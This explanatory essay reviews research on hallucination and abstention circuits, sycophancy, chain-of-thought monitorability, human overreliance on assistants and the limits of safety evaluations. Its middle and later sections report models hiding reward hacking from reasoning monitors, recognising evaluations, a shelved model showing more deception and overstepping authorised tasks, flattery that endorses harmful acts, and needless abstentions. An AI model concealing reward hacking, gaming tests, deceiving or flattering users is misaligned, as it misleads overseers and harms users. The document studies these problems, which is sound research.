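Amplifying the abstaining parts removed a third of the false answers, but needless abstentions rose by almost as many percentage points as false answers fell. If half the questions are answerable, overall accuracy rises from 69.2% to 69.4%. The models had become more cautious without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and a developer could get much the same effect by requiring a higher margin before the model answers. Even with thousandfold amplification, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

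Unexpectedly, removing the answering parts also turned abstentions into answers far more often than answers into abstentions (31.7% versus 3.4%), and it made the margin much worse at separating the questions. So besides pushing towards an answer, these parts seem to carry much of the information about whether the question has one.

Nguyen and colleagues got better results from reading the circuit than from amplifying it. They trained a small separate network on the parts' contributions to predict when the model should abstain. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Those averages imply that false answers to unanswerable questions fell only to about 25%, so most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions. The network also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two sets of questions it had not been trained on.

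These models hold more than they express, but only in that their activations show more clearly than their replies that a question has no answer. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when somebody's birthday is. Kalai and colleagues' theorem predicts errors of that kind, and they may have a different mechanism.

In 2025 Anthropic described nearly the opposite arrangement in one of its Claude models. A "can't answer" response is on by default, and recognising a name switches it off. If the model recognises a name but has no relevant facts about the person, the default still switches off and the model makes something up. This predicts that a model will make things up most often about people who are only partly familiar, and will decline to answer questions about people whose names it doesn't recognise.

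Nguyen and colleagues found a build-up towards answering that later parts of the model have to overcome to abstain, which doesn't look like the default abstention that Anthropic found. But the two accounts concern different models and different questions, so both could be right about their own cases. Recognising a name, for instance, would hardly help with a passage that is missing a fact. A base model has no obvious reason to decline by default, since most text continues without a refusal, so post-training probably supplied the default in Anthropic's case. Nguyen and colleagues tested no base models, so their circuit could have formed in either pre-training or post-training.

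### Where a user's opinion displaces the answer

Sycophancy seems a better candidate for hidden knowledge, because the same model often answers correctly when nobody states a view. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The stated answer was always wrong, but the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models.

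These rates include questions that a model couldn't have answered correctly anyway. A model that guessed at random among four options would match the user 25% of the time without any sycophancy. Three of the seven models, Pythia, OPT and Falcon, are older base models that generally score close to chance on MMLU, so they had little knowledge for the user's opinion to override.

To see where the opinion took effect, the researchers studied two stronger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with the logit lens. This method applies the network's final step, which turns activations into logits, to the activations of an earlier layer. It gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. They scored each option $x$ by its position between the lowest and highest logits:

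$$\mathrm{DS}(x)=\frac{\ell_x-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

With logits of 2, 5, 1 and 3 for A to D, option B scores 1, D scores 0.5 and C scores 0. In Llama's first ten layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear lead, with or without the user's opinion in the prompt. The runs diverged at about layers 16 to 19 of 32, where the correct answer took the lead in runs without the opinion and the user's answer took the lead in runs with it. In the runs with the opinion, the correct answer did not gain a strong lead at any layer.

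The paper's title is therefore slightly misleading. If the model first settled on the correct answer and then dropped it, that answer should lead for a while and then fall behind. Instead, the opinion in the prompt seems to stop it from taking the lead at all. The model can produce the correct answer under another prompt, but it may never fully form that answer under this one. Its confidence also depends on the prompt, and falls when the same answer is moved to the user's turn.

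The logit lens could also have missed an answer in the early layers, because it reads them with a step that the network learned for its last layer, and they may store the answer in another form. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses the effect of small changes in activations to read out concepts from the middle of a network. The improved version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier one, though they present this result as preliminary. Nobody seems to have used it to repeat the experiment on opinions.

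Wang and colleagues used activation patching to test for a cause. When they copied Llama's activations from the plain prompt into the run with an opinion, agreement fell by 36%. The reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the last one, where almost all the computation is done and a swap would change almost any behaviour. Patching layers 16 to 19 would have been a much better test of whether the opinion determines the answer there.

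They also varied who held the opinion. In the first-person version, the user claimed to be an expert and gave a view. In the third-person version, the prompt described an expert and introduced the view with "they believe". All seven models agreed more with the first-person version, by 13.6% on average. In Llama, both versions left the activations almost unchanged until about layer 24, and the first-person version then moved them faster and further than the third-person version did. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that a user's insistence tends to outweigh a professor's plain statement.

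The approval view can easily explain this difference, since agreeing with an absent expert pleases nobody in the conversation. But the difference also appeared in the three base models, which had no preference training, so models can apparently learn from ordinary text that a reply should suit the person it addresses.

A user's claimed expertise made little difference to agreement, which varied by at most 4.4% within any model between self-described beginners, intermediates and experts. Wang and colleagues plotted the activations for the three levels, saw that they overlapped, and concluded that the models do not encode expertise at all. That conclusion is too strong, because such a plot shows only the largest differences among thousands of dimensions. A probe might easily find the smaller ones, since the prompts contained words like "rookie" and "authority". Yao and colleagues did find that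 the source mattered.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and reading it is much easier than reading activations. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It can be unfaithful, as it was on the competition problem where Claude Opus 4.5 derived the wrong fraction but still gave the right answer. Even so, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a monitor can catch far more misbehaviour by reading the reasoning than by looking only at actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning revealed more.

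Written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. If a problem has too many steps for the network to complete before it writes, the model has to put intermediate results in the text, where a person can read them. A model that can solve the problem without writing can leave those results out.

In a November 2026 study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues measured how training affects models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning looks like. The first ability improved as the base model's perplexity fell, and some changes to the network's design also improved it. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the pretraining loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally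 likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning.

Better prediction alone can therefore make a model's written reasoning less informative, even if no later training rewards concealment. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the same strong correlation and argues that every leading laboratory should publish its figures. But Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may still write them out honestly.

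Their result on reinforcement learning differs from one that OpenAI had published in March. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The leading models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. In a version of Olmo 3 that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, compliance fell more than tenfold during training. Different kinds of reinforcement learning probably have different effects, since a reward for correct mathematics doesn't train a model to follow instructions about style.

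Rewarding the reasoning text itself is more clearly dangerous. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google examined a small training run in which the training signal depended on the model's written thoughts, and looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the training signal didn't depend on the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

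That control makes the experiment more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, though it was only one small run. The result resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that hides error messages, because training hid the problem without fixing it. Weaker pressure may do little harm. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and later found no clear loss of monitorability, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

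Training can also tie the text more closely to the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward the mutual information between the reasoning $R$ and the output $Y$:

$$I(R;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid R)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output, and $H(Y\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. If a model gives two answers equally often and the reasoning always reveals which one will follow, the mutual information is one bit; if the reasoning gives no clue, it is zero. In three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, this training restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped models whose reasoning was intact, and the gains came with greater faithfulness.

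A high score alone doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because text that contained only the coming answer would predict it perfectly without explaining anything. So it is encouraging that Anwar and colleagues also found more reasoning that affected the result.

### How far the tools reach

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment illustrates why a successful probe proves little about mechanism. As a control, they trained the same kind of classifier on randomly chosen parts outside the circuit. Its average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.86 for the circuit. So parts that, judging by the gates, hardly affected the decision still contained a fair amount of information about whether a question was answerable. A researcher who had probed only those parts might have mistaken them for the mechanism.

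Most of this evidence also comes from small open models, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed ones. Nguyen and colleagues extended their classifier to models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues did most of their tracing in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and added other sizes of Llama and Qwen when they measured how far an opinion shifted each layer's predictions. Huang and Cai found that post-training had different effects on how often small and large models gave way, so the internal causes may differ with size too.

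Developers can look inside their own models, but they have become less hopeful of a full explanation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text have been more tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

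Anthropic made its change partly because written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers will therefore need to read activations more often, but their tools for doing so are still unreliable.

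*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses work by the company Goodfire, which argues that individual neurons are more interpretable than most people assumed. In Goodfire's experiments, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons responded to a single kind of context for a single reason. At least some of this probably applies to the leading laboratories' models, but their designs are secret, so outsiders can't check.

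## Does trust in a model follow its reliability?

Most people who use an assistant judge it by its words and by what they remember of its earlier answers, without seeing its activations or token probabilities. Ideally they would rely on it only when it is right, but in experiments they often follow good and bad advice about equally. Evaluators know much more about a model than users do, but they too must infer from a limited sample of its behaviour how far to rely on it.

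### Following an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

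In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after every conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
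|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much participants relied on its advice. With feedback, participants learned from the record, but 61% of those unsure of their own answer still took the assistant's advice after seeing it get all four answers wrong. Reliance fell to 21% only when participants had feedback and were confident in their own answer.

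The 61% is a bit less alarming than it looks, because people who are barely sure of an answer may change it anyway on a second look. For a participant with confidence $c$, on a scale from 0 to 1, Jones and colleagues put the probability of such a change at

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

That is about 40% in the first experiment and 3% in the third, so the assistant that was always wrong added roughly 21 percentage points in the first and 18 in the third. The difference between 61% and 21% comes mostly from how sure people were at the start, and much less from greater resistance to the assistant.

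People did notice bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, among participants without feedback who disagreed with the assistant, it persuaded 81% when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But in the fifth conversation, participants without feedback who had met only false arguments were no more wary of the assistant than those who had met only true ones. They seem to have judged each false claim separately and not treated it as evidence about the assistant.

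People's reports about the assistant also differed from their behaviour. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most of them still followed it. Survey answers about trust may therefore not match behaviour either. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how made-up answers had affected their trust. About 49% of users reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant loss. Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation, and some participants did describe trusting a model less when more was at stake. They may well believe that they do this, but the survey can't show whether they do.

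A user might also try to expose a wrong answer by arguing with it. Across the four experiments, the models gave up their assigned position in 8% of conversations where it was false and in one of 1,467 where it was true. In this setting, a position that a model gave up was almost certainly false. Standing firm was very weak evidence that a position was true, since a model that stands firm is right only about 52% of the time if true and false positions are equally common. In ordinary use, backing down is a weaker sign of error than it was in these experiments, because chat models often drop right answers when a user objects.

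When the assistant's opening message included flattery, the odds of persuading the participant were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. No other opening tactic was significantly associated with success. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were not.

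These experiments are an extreme case. The models lied because they were told to, the participants earned nothing for accuracy, and the first three experiments used students at one American university. But an assistant that is always wrong should be the easiest to catch. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the AA-Omniscience benchmark, gets about 12% of the benchmark's questions wrong. People who don't react to an error rate of 100% are unlikely to react to one of 12% without help.

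### Trust in human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the instructions described both only as "an advisor". All the decision-makers got feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, they adopted the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. After the adviser had given four right answers, they adopted the model's answer in 90% of the final disagreements and the human's in 51%. When half of the adviser's earlier answers had been wrong, the figures were 55% and 45%.

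Trust in the model therefore started high, and errors lowered it. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the assistant more as it proved reliable. The 83% slightly overstates people's initial trust in the model, because advisers were arguing for the truth in about 80% of those first conversations. In the group where true and false positions were equally likely, the model still won 74% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers.

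The model's advantage came from better arguments, and doesn't show that people prefer a machine's advice as such. Participants who talked to a human were no better than chance at recognising that, and those who thought they were talking to an AI were about as easy to persuade as the rest (51% versus 47%). The model's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers. The advisers often knew no more than the people they were advising, and had to argue against their own first answer about half the time, so a physics teacher would have been a fairer comparison. Even when they were defending the true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with under 5% for the model.

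### What readers take from the wording

An assistant's wording could warn readers when an answer is doubtful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's explanations convey its uncertainty to readers. They recorded the probability a model assigned to its answer, had the model write an explanation, and showed participants the question and the explanation. Participants then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The study tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia, with 301 participants in the main experiments.

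The researchers measure two gaps between people and the model. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each one's confidence matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025) reported when the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

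Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Readers would probably have been less overconfident on an ordinary mix of questions, where the models do better. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of length, which is more worrying because assistants write long explanations by default.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to answer translated exam questions and to include a phrase such as "I think" or "It's definitely" in each answer. GPT-4o got 15% of its strongly worded answers wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The error rate for such answers was 39% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The Llama models were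 about as accurate when they sounded sure as when they hedged, so their wording did not help readers judge whether an answer was right.

The researchers then recruited bilingual speakers and showed them hard geography questions with only the opening words of an answer. Participants chose either to rely on the model or to look the answer up themselves. They relied on strong wording 65% of the time on average. To estimate the risk for each language, Rathi and colleagues multiplied two rates:

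$$P(\text{person relies}\mid\text{strong wording})\times P(\text{answer wrong}\mid\text{strong wording})$$

For GPT-4o in English, this is 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7%. In Japanese it is 0.79 × 0.15, or about 12%. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but the same people who took an English hedge as a warning were more likely to rely on a Japanese one.

The product is only a rough guide because it combines exam questions with geography questions and assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That assumption is reasonable when they see only the opening words. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, though the way people read hedges will have changed much less.

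Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. The open reward model described earlier gave plain wording its highest scores, so training with such a model would favour the wording that people are least likely to check.

### Flattering answers win more trust

Personal advice makes the problem harder, because people can seldom look up whether they treated a friend badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do.

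Human replies to general requests for advice endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Cheng and colleagues summarise this as endorsing users' actions 49% more often than people do. They probably mean percentage points, because the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

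The size of the effect depends partly on the method. The rates count only answers that clearly approve or disapprove, which left a median of 885 out of 3,027 answers per model for the advice questions. The Reddit figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to reply with one of two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the writer 50% of the time. The human figure is 0% because of how they selected the posts. Including posts whose writers the community had cleared would show whether the models lean towards the user or cannot judge these disputes. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

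The experiments on people are stronger. In two, about 1,600 participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. It had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as either justified or unacceptable.

Approving replies made participants more certain that they were right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They also made participants less willing to apologise or put things right, by 10%, 21% and 28% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

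Participants nevertheless preferred the approving assistant. In the live conversations and the first set of imagined disputes, they rated it 6% to 8% higher on competence and dependability and 6% to 9% higher on moral character, and their wish to use it again was 13% stronger. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving assistant. In the imagined disputes, other people had already judged the user to be at fault, so by that standard participants trusted the worse advice more.

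In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied only the label, telling some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the approving replies influenced them just as much under either label. Together with the experiment on human advisers, this suggests that people are persuaded by what a model writes and give it little extra trust for being a model. Labelling a text as AI-written would therefore probably not protect them from its influence.

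The main weakness is that the other assistant was told to find the user's behaviour unacceptable, so some of the 13% may reflect a dislike of being scolded. There was no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues considered one but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A frank but sympathetic assistant would have been a more useful comparison, because that is what a developer would want to build.

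### From users' trust back to training

If people rate flattering answers more highly, a developer who trains on their ratings will get a more flattering model, and its users will then rate it highly. Cheng and colleagues believe this has probably happened already, though their experiments didn't train any models. The clearest case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of the reward, then withdrew in April 2025.

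The loop doesn't need ratings, because a developer may keep the version that people use most. Suppose that after each session, 60% of people return to a frank assistant and 68% return to a flattering one, a relative difference of 13%. After five sessions, 8% of the first group and 15% of the second would remain. These return rates are invented, and participants reported only an intention to return, but the example shows how a modest preference can look like a large success in usage figures. The users who stay also supply more of the later ratings, so the developer hears less and less from people who disliked the flattery.

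The strength of the loop depends on the subject. In public preference data, raters' overall preference for undeserved agreement was small, but in Chatbot Arena it looked much larger when users made mistaken claims about morals or other people, a situation close to the one Cheng and colleagues studied. A developer who averages ratings over coding, homework and quarrels may see hardly any sign of the problem.

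A developer can also weaken the loop, as OpenAI tried to do by using a sycophancy score in training GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will lead companies to do this, and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release. Their doubt is reasonable, since a company that reduces flattery may lose users to competitors that don't. But bad publicity can also push companies to reduce flattery, and after April 2025 it evidently led OpenAI to change its release process.

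### What a good test score shows

Evaluators get the feedback that users lack, because they know the right answers. They still have to generalise from the test to everything else the model will do. Suppose a model passes all of $n$ independent tests. The highest failure rate $p$ that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

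A model that passes all 1,000 of its tests could still fail 0.3% of the time, which would mean 3,000 failures in a product that handles a million conversations a day. Even this estimate assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they never are. Most of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm showed few problems on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, but they made many more mistakes when a user mentioned feeling sad.

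A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. More tests of the same kind don't help then, because they sample only how it behaves when tested. The formula would still give a reassuring number, but that number would apply to the model under test rather than in ordinary use.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It asked readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the signs that the model could recognise evaluations, and the limits of the company's monitoring.

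OpenAI also said which tests it had built after training. This matters especially for honesty, because a model can learn to pass one kind of test. GPT-5's reasoning model, for example, improved far more on a test that closely resembled its training than on a broader one. If a developer reports a single honesty score without describing the training, readers can't tell whether the test resembled the training or was broader.

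The same update revised a section on what OpenAI calls verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such passages help evaluators because they show that a good result may be a response to the grader. Evaluators can conclude much less from their absence, because a model that can solve problems without writing out its reasoning might also take the grader into account without writing about it.

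The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* accepts that GPT-6 Astra was more responsible than GPT-5.6 Sol when browsing and in workplace settings, more robust to jailbreaks, and safer in high-risk scenarios while also helping with more of the safe requests. But the post points out that a model that attempts less misconduct would look much the same from outside as one that hides it better. The worry is fair, though it can't be the whole assessment, because then no result could ever count in a model's favour. OpenAI's broad monitoring of the model in use, which the post welcomes, at least adds evidence from outside the tests.

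Test results can still change a release. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

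Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, it will probably look better than it otherwise would, so any deception that still appears should be taken seriously. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra therefore shows that OpenAI's tests can catch some problems and that the company will sometimes act on them, but it is not evidence that the models that passed are free of the same faults. If a developer trains the next version on material resembling the failed test, a later pass will be weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt would have been.

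### Helping trust follow reliability

Feedback on outcomes made the clearest difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Some users also get this feedback in everyday use. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the code runs, while someone who asked how to handle a quarrel may never learn whether the advice was good. Reliance should therefore match reliability better in programming than in personal advice, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

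Feedback can also lower trust too much. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues saw one example of a made-up answer and reported feeling insecure about every answer an AI had ever given. That person may now reject right answers along with wrong ones. People need to learn where a model fails, and they can't learn that from one striking error.

Honest expressions of doubt can help trust follow reliability because they apply to individual answers. When Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers became better at judging how accurate the model was and at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This change only requires wording that reflects the model's existing probabilities more accurately.

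But a model's hedges can't be more reliable than the confidence they express. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies in which models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of the paper's examples, a model cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but loses more than half of its right answers. Hedging loses less information than withholding, since the user still gets the answer and can decide whether to check it. Hedging works only if readers take it as a warning, so developers need to test hedging phrases with speakers of each language.

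Tests should also resemble real conversations more closely. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the share of conversations in which a model gave up its assigned position rose from 0.8% in a participant's first conversation to 9% in the fifth. Giving way was usually right in these experiments, and the choice of questions explains part of the rise, but a test made of single questions could not have detected any change. Realistic tests would include users who are upset, have already made up their minds, or have been talking to the assistant for an hour.

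Such tests should record what people do with the answers, because people may give flattering answers high ratings. Before releasing a model, a developer could run the five-conversation experiment without telling the model which answer to defend, and count how often people follow its answer when it is right and when it is wrong.
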